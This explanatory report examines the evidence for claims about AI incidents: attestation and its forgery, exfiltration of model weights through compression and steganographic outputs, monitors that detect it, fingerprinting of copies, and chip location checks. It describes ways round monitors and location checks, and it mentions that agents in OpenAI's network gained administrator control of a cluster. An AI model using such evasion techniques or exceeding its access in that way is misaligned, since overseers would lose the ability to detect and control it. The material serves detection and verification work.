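In the summer of 2026, Sokolov proposed binding attestation of the machine to the agent's log of its actions. The agent's software writes a signed record of each action, including who authorised it and what happened. It then hashes the outcome with a nonce from the verifier, and the security chip includes this hash in its next quote. Attaching a different outcome later would invalidate the quote.

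A reviewer would judge the action and the platform separately. They would use the log to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The platform would be attested if its quote matched the expected values, contested if it did not, and expired if the evidence was out of date. An authorised action on a contested platform would be a serious warning, because the company's log would look normal while the hardware evidence showed that something other than the expected software had been running.

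Sokolov tested the idea with a security chip simulated in software. The verifier accepted a valid quote, flagged one in which the model's measurement had changed, detected a replayed quote, and rejected a forged outcome. The test used no real chip or model, and a made-up hash stood in for the weights. It therefore shows that the protocol works, but not that the hardware would resist an attack.

The scheme would be most useful against a company that rewrites an agent's history after an incident. Like any log, it would not help if the approved software recorded a false outcome.

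### Forged attestations

Remote attestation depends on the signing keys staying secret. On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced an attack called TEE.fail. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for the protected areas that confidential computing creates. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted signing keys from Intel servers with Intel's highest trust status. They could then sign any report they liked for software running with no protection.

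The attacker needs physical access to the server to attach a device to its memory. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

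The attack broke attestation on Intel's chips for both TDX and the older SGX. On AMD's newest server processors, the researchers extracted keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report extracting the chip's own attestation key. They did not extract Nvidia's keys, but with a forged Intel report they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while their GPU work ran unprotected. That would undermine the example of the 500 servers, where the verifier relies on reports from both chips.

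In its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), Intel listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 processors, and repeated that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protections. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for the same reason. AMD has made exceptions. In December 2025 it released updates for another physical attack that it also considered out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in existing processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for a redesign unrealistic.

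Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware describes as a software-only attack that lets a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge AMD's reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. With that secret, an attacker can forge reports that show any firmware version, including the latest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, says that AMD has patched the flaw the attack first relied on. However, an owner who extracted a chip's secret before the patch could presumably keep forging reports that show the patched version.

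Software-only attacks matter especially for claims about AI systems, because an agent cannot open a server and attach a device, but agents in OpenAI's network did gain administrator control of a whole cluster. An investigator should therefore check whether the machines were vulnerable to any known software attack on the date in question before relying on their attestation reports.

Since TEE.fail, users have begun to ask where a machine is and who controls it, as well as what it runs. Intel has introduced ownership endorsements, in which the organisation that controls a server signs a statement naming that machine. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to a check on Intel machines. According to the Ritual essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or began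 to do so, rather than admitting any machine with a valid attestation.

### When the owner is the suspect

Intel and AMD designed confidential computing mainly for customers who rent machines in a cloud provider's data centre. Guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the hardware, and the provider would lose customers if its staff tampered with it. An ownership endorsement is useful in that setting because it shows that the server is in the provider's building rather than somewhere an attacker controls.

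An AI company accused of hiding an incident may own the building that houses its servers, in which case its staff can work on them unsupervised for months. An endorsement signed by the company confirms only that the company controls the evidence. A company with a billion-dollar cluster can also easily afford the attack. Each forged report still carries the identity of the chip whose key signed it, so the company would need to extract a key for each server it wanted to impersonate. At 15 minutes each, 500 servers would take 125 hours, but the company would probably have only a few machines to hide.

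Keeping the scheme secret would be harder than the technical work. Someone would have to buy the equipment and fit it to live servers, and an employee who objected could expose them. Attestation from a large, well-known cluster is therefore still worth having, but it should count for less when it favours the party that holds the machines.

Reports are also more credible when they count against whoever controls the machines. If they show that an unaudited model was running, they are strong evidence against the company, which had no reason to forge them. After a government takes over the cluster, reports that support the official account deserve the same suspicion as reports that favored the company before the takeover. Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat either side host the machines that produce such evidence, and suggests cloud providers. AI companies that already rent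 their clusters may partly meet this condition, but a provider that has also invested in the company is not neutral.

### The chipmakers as root of trust

Every chain of certificates leads back to a company. AMD keeps a root key in secure hardware and uses it to sign a key for each processor family, which signs a certificate for each chip. Intel and Nvidia have their own roots. Nvidia also supplies the expected values and runs the revocation service, so a verifier checking an Nvidia GPU relies on the company at every stage.

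Whoever controls a root key could certify a signing key for a chip that does not exist, and reports signed with that key would pass every signature check. According to Sakurai, the manufacturer also knows each chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. If so, the manufacturer could also imitate a real chip. The Ritual essay describes it as almost certain, though speculative, that Intel and AMD keep such secrets. There is no public evidence that any of the three has forged a report.

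Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies subject to US legal orders. If the US government announced that a model had escaped and cited attestation reports as proof, Chinese or EU officials would have to trust American chipmakers as well as American officials. Nvidia also earns much of its revenue from the AI companies whose conduct its chips would be used to check.

As one remedy, Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on machines from several manufacturers, so that each party can later choose which attestation to trust. But every additional machine holds a copy of the secret weights and test data, and a single compromised one could leak them. The approach also works better for CPUs than for GPUs, because a cluster built on Nvidia's chips has no second manufacturer to confirm its GPU reports. It also gives a foreign government little extra assurance if all the manufacturers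 are American.

Chipmakers could also publish every key certificate and firmware version in a witnessed log, much as certificate issuers do for websites. Verifiers would then reject any chip or firmware that was not in the log. This would expose a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, or firmware made for one customer, but not the secret use of a real chip's key. Firmware logs are also of limited use if nobody can examine the firmware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware files for its protected virtual machines and signs their measurements but does not release the source code, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the firmware does.

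The same essay describes research into open chips that would need no manufacturer's endorsement, but says these will probably take years. Until then, inspectors can visit the machines. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use confidential computing, already sends people to confirm that a particular provider controls particular processors. Checking every processor by hand is slow, but inspectors could examine a random sample for attached devices and compare the chips with the enrolment list.

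Suppose the owner has tampered with 25 of the cluster's 500 servers. Inspectors who examine 60 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one tampered server. If the owner has tampered with only one, the chance falls to 12%. Inspectors should therefore also examine any server with missed checks or unexplained restarts, and they need to arrive before the owner has time to remove a device.

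## Evidence that model weights left, or stayed

Attestation can identify the model on a server, but it cannot show whether someone has also copied the weights elsewhere. The best starting point for that question is their size. The weights of a large model may take up a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Sending them over a link that carries 1 gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours:

```
8,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds
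```

A gateway at the edge of the data centre can record the time, destination and volume of every connection. A two-hour transfer at full speed would stand out in this record even if the thief encrypted the data, because encryption hides the contents but not the volume. As with any recorder, whoever controls the model's servers must not be able to tamper with the gateway.

A large transfer does not prove theft, because AI companies move weights between their own sites and back up datasets of similar size. Investigators would have to trace each large transfer to its destination and ask whoever runs that machine what arrived.

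### How small a stolen copy can be

A thief can also shrink the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) compressed models much further than companies do for everyday use. Unlike a company, a thief doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly and well, and can repair the damage later with more training.

Brown and colleagues stored a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, in 1.15 bits per weight instead of the usual 16. After training to repair the compressed model, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The same training applied to random weights gave 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed weights. A model with 7 billion weights did worse, losing five points even at about 3 bits per weight, though its repair training was much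 shorter. Brown and colleagues estimate that weights can be compressed 16 to 100 times. They base the upper end mainly on how accurately they could reconstruct the weights of larger models, but they did not fully test those models as working systems.

Compression changes what investigators should look for in the traffic record:

| Size of the copy | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
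|---|---|---|
| 1 TB (uncompressed) | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 62.5 GB (16 times smaller) | 8 minutes | 5.8 days |
| 10 GB (100 times smaller) | 80 seconds | 22 hours |

An alarm that looks only for terabyte transfers would miss both of the smaller copies.

### What a capped link can exclude

A company that limits how much data can leave a data centre can rule out some escapes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable attackers, calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even when nobody notices an attempted theft.

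To exclude an escape over a particular link, investigators compare two quantities:

```
cap × time  <  smallest useful copy
```

An outbound cap of 1 megabit per second lets out at most 10.8 GB a day, or 54 GB in five days. That rules out a 62.5 GB copy of the weights leaving in five days, but not a 10 GB copy. Over a year, the same cap would let out 3.9 TB, so it could not rule out a slow theft of either copy.

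A counter of actual traffic gives a tighter bound. If only 3 GB left over the link in the disputed week, no complete 10 GB copy did. Pieces could have left earlier, so the count has to start when the company first put the weights behind the link.

The standard relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that must leave, and requires other controls where they are not. A popular chatbot may need those controls, because providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text is easier to compress than weights. The most capable models might only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.

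### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server could avoid any unusual transfer by using steganography to hide the weights in the model's normal-looking answers. A model often has several plausible next words, and the choice between them can encode a hidden bit. The volume of the answers does not change.

Stealing model weights through a service's outputs is slow, so it matters how long the company keeps its records. Brown and colleagues estimated that for a model about the size of GPT-4, behind a service with 100 million daily users, stealing the uncompressed weights through text alone would take about 16 years. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 would reduce this to about 190 days, or to less than four days if the service also produces images. A company that deletes its records after 90 days could not reconstruct the 190-day leak.

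Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the problem as a game:

1. The thief prepares one program for the company's server and another for an accomplice outside.
2. The server's program receives a random string of bits, which stands in for the weights, and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
3. It writes an answer with the string hidden inside.
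4. A checker, called the warden, inspects the answer. If the warden flags it, the thief loses.
5. Otherwise the accomplice tries to recover the string, and wins only if every bit is right.

A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the thief's chance of winning is barely better than guessing. In one version of the game, the accomplice also knows the seed, which makes the warden's task harder.

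Their warden works by re-running answers. A model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one using random numbers derived from the seed. A trusted machine with the same weights, prompt and seed should pick the same token. Occasionally it picks a different one, because chips add numbers in varying orders and the rounding differs slightly. Rinberg and colleagues sent an OpenAI model the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and mapped how the answers diverged. At about 95% of the points on the map, every answer that had got that far continued with the same token. The checks then go as follows:

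- A gateway logs every prompt and answer with its seed and model version.
- A separate machine re-runs a random sample. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it.
- For each token, it estimates how likely it is that rounding differences alone produced that choice.
- It flags tokens that are too unlikely, and treats them as more serious if the model had also ranked them low.

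The thief can hide data only by choosing among tokens the warden would accept. The thief can hide nothing at a position with one acceptable token, one bit where there are two, and two bits where there are four. Adding these up over all positions gives an upper limit on how much data any method can hide, including methods not yet discovered.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts. For the largest model, the warden cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without checks. At that rate, a terabyte that could have left in about a day would take over 200 days.

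The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives one below 0.01%. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to five wrongly flagged tokens per answer, and the second up to one per 20 answers. The estimate of 200 days is for uncompressed weights. If a thief first compressed them 16-fold, it would fall to less than two weeks.

The limit also depends on an honest checking machine, complete logs, and a sample and seeds that the thief cannot predict or choose. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the logged answers in a Merkle tree, so the methods for tamper-evident logs apply too. Their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, which matters for a claim that an AI copied itself out. If an agent read the weight files and wrote their contents into its output, the re-run would match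 the logged answers perfectly, because the model did produce that text. Investigators would have to find the copying in the transcript or the traffic record.

### Alarms over a long watch

A company would run these checks for months, so small error rates add up. If each honest answer has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across 1,000 answers is 63%. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes it easier to steal the weights slowly without being detected.

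Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, addressed this in October 2026 by combining weak evidence across answers. Their monitor looks for answers in which the server's token differs from the re-run even though the two leading candidates were not close. It first measures how often this happens in honest traffic, then keeps a running score that starts at 1:

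```
new score = old score × (1 + bet × (event - normal rate))
```

The event is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. With a normal rate of 10% and a bet of 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and no mismatch halves it. In honest traffic these changes average out, so the score does not tend to grow. A mathematical result from 1939 then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. The full monitor averages seven such scores and sounds the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of any false alarm stays below 1% however long the company watches, even after allowing for errors in measuring the normal rate.

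In 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, the monitor always caught a thief who did not know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no false alarms, though the streams resampled a limited set of recorded answers. The classifier from Rinberg and colleagues, set to sound an alarm at the first token in its most serious class, missed this thief every time and raised false alarms on nearly all honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had not recommended that setting and left each company to decide how to combine flagged tokens.

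A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit the hidden bits to places where two tokens were nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this thief every time when they leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed a slightly higher rate, 0.030, in every stream of 250 answers. At that rate, leaking an uncompressed terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, so this is a poor way to steal a large model, but a thief could leak a password or an encryption key unnoticed. The guarantee also no longer holds if the mix of prompts or the serving software changes, so the company has to measure the normal rate again after each update.

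### Matching a suspected copy

Evidence can also come from outside the company, when someone finds a model on a stranger's computer and suspects that it is the company's. A matching hash confirms the suspicion, but if the thief has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), investigators need a test that still works after the weights have changed.

Companies can prepare for theft by watermarking their model weights with a faint pattern that only someone with a secret key can read. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit watermark recording when and where a copy was made, and the embedding took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They could still read every bit after brief fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately. Using a different mark on each server would narrow down where the theft happened, which comparing the stolen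 weights with the originals cannot do.

If a model has no watermark, investigators can compare its weights directly with another model's. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, so similar units in two models trained from different random starting points would share positions only by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether their positions agree. Among 21 models with the same design, the researchers correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of its parent's original amount. The researchers also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2.

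A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that realigns the units before comparing them. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, although it lacks the first test's exact guarantee against false matches. *FNF* (2026) instead compares the models' internal activity to recognise a copy even after its owner has added layers or resized it.

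A match shows that two models are related, but not that one was stolen. The tests by Zhu and colleagues cannot distinguish a fine-tuned copy from a model that shares an ancestor with the original. If the company had built its secret model on Llama 2, many public models would match it too. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) argues from patterns in the weights that Pangu Pro MoE may derive from Qwen-2.5 14B. This has not been established, but even if it is right, nobody had to steal Qwen-2.5's weights, because they were public.

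Investigators can often only send questions to the suspected model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that separately trained models can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned copy, so similar answers are weak evidence of copying. The paper instead uses the order of the training data, because models memorize data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random, only a model descended from that training run should show a pattern of memorization that matches the order of the run's data.

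In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance that unrelated models would match as strongly was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. Three of the models with the weakest results had lost much of their quality in fine-tuning. The results also suggested that the documentation for one widely used research model listed the wrong training data.

If investigators have only text that the model wrote, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred but requires retraining part of the original model, and in small-scale tests it failed once fine-tuning used about 1% as much data as the original training. All versions need the order of the original training data, which companies usually keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The company should have published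 a commitment to that order before the dispute, because otherwise it could invent an order that fits the suspected copy.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, can reproduce abilities without any weights leaving. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Zhu and colleagues' tests treat a distilled model as independent, which is correct if the question is whether weights escaped. Officials who notice a familiar style or skills in a foreign model could easily mistake distillation for an escape.

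### Why an escape is easier to prove than to exclude

A single recovered copy can prove that model weights escaped, provided that the weights were secret, the copy matches the company's own version and the company had not authorised it. It does not show who took the weights, since an employee, a foreign intelligence service and an agent acting alone could all leave identical files. If the copy surfaces only after officials have taken control of the company's servers, they could have made it themselves, unless an outsider had already recorded its hash.

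No record can prove the opposite in general, because it covers only certain channels. Rinberg and colleagues list several routes that their checks on answers do not cover, and Brown and colleagues exclude insiders with USB drives from their analysis. Investigators would need other evidence for each:

| Route | Why checks on answers miss it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with valid access | Uploads the weights to outside storage | Access logs, storage provider's records |
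| Training systems | A job saves weights where others can read them | File permissions and access logs |
| Backups | The copy comes from another system | Backup and encryption-key logs |
| Removable media | Nothing crosses the network | Drive inventories, cameras, searches |
| Timing of replies | The delays carry the message, not the words | Timing records from the gateway |

A thief can combine routes, for example by obtaining an encrypted backup of the weights and then sending out its key, which is small enough to fit under almost any traffic cap. A low traffic count is therefore weak evidence that the weights stayed if the company cannot account for its backups.

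An honest denial should state its limits. For example, a company could say that no more than 3 GB left its model servers over two named links between March 1 and March 14, and that it has accounted for every backup drive. Outsiders could check that statement, but not a claim that the weights never left. Even an innocent company could not satisfy an emergency law that required it to prove no copy existed anywhere, and officials required to produce a copy would fail if a thief kept the files hidden. It would be more reasonable to ask the company to account for the routes it controls, and to ask officials which route they believe the weights took and what evidence they have.

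## Chip location verification

An escaped model needs chips to run on, and those chips have a physical location. Chip location verification means checking remotely roughly where a particular AI chip is. Its supporters in Washington mainly want to catch smugglers who take Nvidia's best chips to China in breach of US export controls. But if officials announce that a stolen model is running in a certain country, both they and their critics may cite the records from these location checks.

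### Distance from delay

The most discussed method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In outline, a check has three steps:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge.
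2. The chip replies with its attested identity, using a built-in key as in remote attestation.
3. The landmark checks the reply and notes how long the round trip took.

The round-trip time (RTT) limits how far away the chip can be:

```
d ≤ v × RTT / 2
```

Here d is the distance and v is the speed of the signal. The time is halved because the signal has to go there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km:

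```
d ≤ 200 km/ms × 5 ms / 2 = 500 km
```

Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold smuggled chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables follow indirect routes and the chip takes time to respond. A cautious investigator would use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in air, in case part of the route is a radio link. The limit then rises to 750 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

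The chip must lie inside every landmark's circle, so adding landmarks narrows the area. If a second landmark in Penang, in north-western Malaysia, gets a reply from the same chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of Penang. Singapore is about 600 km from Penang, so the chip cannot be in Singapore. The two circles overlap in a zone about 300 km wide that includes Kuala Lumpur and a stretch of the Sumatran coast.

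A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. Extra delay only enlarges the circle of possible locations, so it can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delay would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. Network congestion has the same effect, so a checker should send many challenges and use the fastest reply. Even then, a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away.

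Satellite positioning signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls, and a smuggler can fake them. The receiver also calculates its own position, so the checker would have to trust equipment that the suspect controls.

### Relays, stolen keys and silent chips

A smuggler could set up a relay in Malaysia that passes each challenge on to a chip in China. If the landmark times an ordinary network signal and accepts the signature separately, the relay can answer the signal immediately and fetch the signature later. The landmark should therefore time the signed reply, so that the measured delay includes the trip to China and back. This loosens the limit, because the delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows by 400 km.

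A stolen key defeats the check, because a computer at the approved address could sign for a chip in another country. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. The TEE.fail researchers did not extract Nvidia's keys, but a well-funded attacker might still try to.

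Chips that stay offline do not reply. Some legitimate data centres have no outside connection for security reasons, so a missing reply is not evidence of smuggling, and someone has to visit the site to check.

### The H100 demonstration

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes a working demonstration on the H100, an Nvidia chip that US rules keep out of China. A small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. Transformer reports that the demonstration used Google cloud servers, which suggests that landmark operators could rent machines instead of building their own. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

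The Foundation for American Innovation says that such methods have a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), enough to identify the country almost every time. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km). Both organisations are campaigning for legislation on chip location, and neither presents its figure as a result of the H100 demonstration. With a median of 60 miles, half the estimates are off by more than that, which could place a chip in the wrong country where borders are close. Johor Bahru in Malaysia, for example, is less than 30 km from central Singapore.

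These figures probably describe a best estimate under normal network conditions, which an uncooperative owner can distort. The limit set by the speed of light is less precise but more reliable in a dispute, because the owner cannot shrink it without stealing a key. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

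### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service for data centres. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings from each GPU to a portal hosted by Nvidia. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service estimates where the equipment is by combining these readings with communication delays. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the estimate is about as accurate as one based on an internet address. Internet addresses usually identify the right country but often the wrong city.

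Nvidia now calls the service Fleet Intelligence and has added remote GPU attestation. Attestation initially worked only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, so it did not cover the older H100.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

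The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, AI Frontiers cites an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, though the range runs from tens of thousands to a million. The new requirement does not apply to the large American cloud providers or to AI companies' own data centres in the United States, where many disputes about an escape would begin.

Buyers may accept tracking if it helps them get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the tool if that helped it win export approval. The US government can therefore enforce location checks by withholding chips, much as Chrome enforces certificate logging by rejecting unlogged certificates.

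### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. A July 2025 draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the mechanisms that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
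- pings, which are timed signals of the kind described above, from a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce considers able to verify location with significant confidence.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the bill still treats these mechanisms as alternatives and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require one. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could remove incriminating equipment before auditors arrive.

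The committee also changed what companies must report. The 2025 draft required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee's version requires companies to report whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. Congested networks and faulty servers can cause such failures, so the department's files could contain many reports of harmless faults, which officials could quote selectively to allege that a cluster had disappeared.

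In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

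Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's public conduct supports this account. The company acknowledged in 2025 that sending limited location data was technically feasible, and it now requires some customers to send it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, relays Bloomberg's view that the new policy departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The industry's objection is stronger if "feasible" means reliable against determined smugglers, because nobody has shown that kind of reliability on a large scale.

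As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law, but congressional leaders plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, agreed on December 3. The final text had not appeared by December 4. Faisal describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so exporters might be able to comply without pings. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, they may not have to comply until December 2027.

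### What location says about an escape

Location records are most useful for testing a specific claim. Suppose officials say that 2,000 GPUs have disappeared from the company's site in Malaysia and are now running the escaped model in another country. If landmarks near the site get fast, correctly signed replies from all 2,000 chips, and nobody has stolen their keys, the claim is wrong. The company should ask for new checks immediately, because last week's record does not show where the chips are today.

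The records could also contradict a claim that names a site. If officials say a copy is running on a company's registered cluster in Jakarta, and those chips respond from Kuala Lumpur, the claim is false as stated. But the Jakarta building could still contain unregistered chips.

A correct location does not show what a chip is computing. A thief could rent registered chips in an approved data centre and run the stolen weights on them over the internet, and the chips would pass every location check. Export controls have the same gap, which is why the Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026. Investigators would need software attestation or the cloud provider's records to find out what the chips were running.

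The claim that a model is "somewhere on the internet" is much harder to test, because it names no chips. The copy could be on hardware that the act's export rules would not cover, such as older chips, Chinese chips or machines that never left the United States. It would also need very few chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so two standard servers, with 16 H100s between them, can hold a terabyte of weights on 13. If a register accounted for 99.9% of a million H100s, the missing 1,000 could hold more than 70 copies of a model that size.

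A register can therefore help stop large-scale smuggling but still miss an escaped model. It would be more useful for checking a claim that the model is training a successor on 50,000 chips, since a cluster that large is harder to assemble from unregistered hardware. If other evidence links a copy of the model to particular chips, their location shows which government has the authority to switch them off.

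### Who would keep the records

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund denies that the act permits government surveillance. It says companies would hold the location data and would notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the July 2025 draft allows the Commerce Department to keep its own record of each chip's location and current user, and to require licence holders to supply the information. The committee's version still allows this. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI.

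| Scheme | Likely holder of the record | US government's access |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's portal, with a view for the customer | Export audits |
| Pings under the act | Companies that run the checks | Reports of failed checks, optional register |
| Audits under the act | Auditor or exporter | Same |
| Certifications under the act | US company that controls the chips | Same |

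Under the certification option, an American AI company could vouch for its own chips abroad. That may be acceptable for export control, because the company has little reason to help smugglers, but not when the company itself is the suspect. Most of the other likely holders are also American, so foreign governments would have the same reason for doubt as with attestation reports.

Landmark operators could also lie. An operator that reports 5 milliseconds for a reply that took 50 makes a distant chip appear nearby. If several countries ran landmarks, a false measurement would conflict with the others. They could also send outside witnesses daily commitments to their measurements.

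### Back doors and privacy

Critics compare the act to the Clipper Chip, a US government proposal from the 1990s for an encryption device with a built-in way for the authorities to read private messages. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replied in AI Frontiers that a ping doesn't reveal what the chip is doing or even exactly where it is. This is a good answer for pings but a weaker one for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects readings on power, temperature and performance. In arguing that location data is comparatively harmless, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund itself mentions that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model.

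Opponents also fear a kill switch, a means of disabling chips remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" one, but the July 2025 draft does not prohibit it. The draft says only that nothing in the act directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism such as a kill switch. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which advanced GPUs would need an operating licence, verified before they could connect. Whoever issued the licences would have something close to a kill switch. A government facing a real escape might want that power, but foreign buyers have good reason to worry about it.

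Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and critics of the act warn that tracking could drive customers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters reply that the United States could sell more chips abroad if it could check where they went. Both effects are plausible. Which one is larger also matters for evidence about escapes, because when buyers switch to untracked chips, there is more hardware on which a stolen model could run undetected.

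## Claims that an AI erased its own traces

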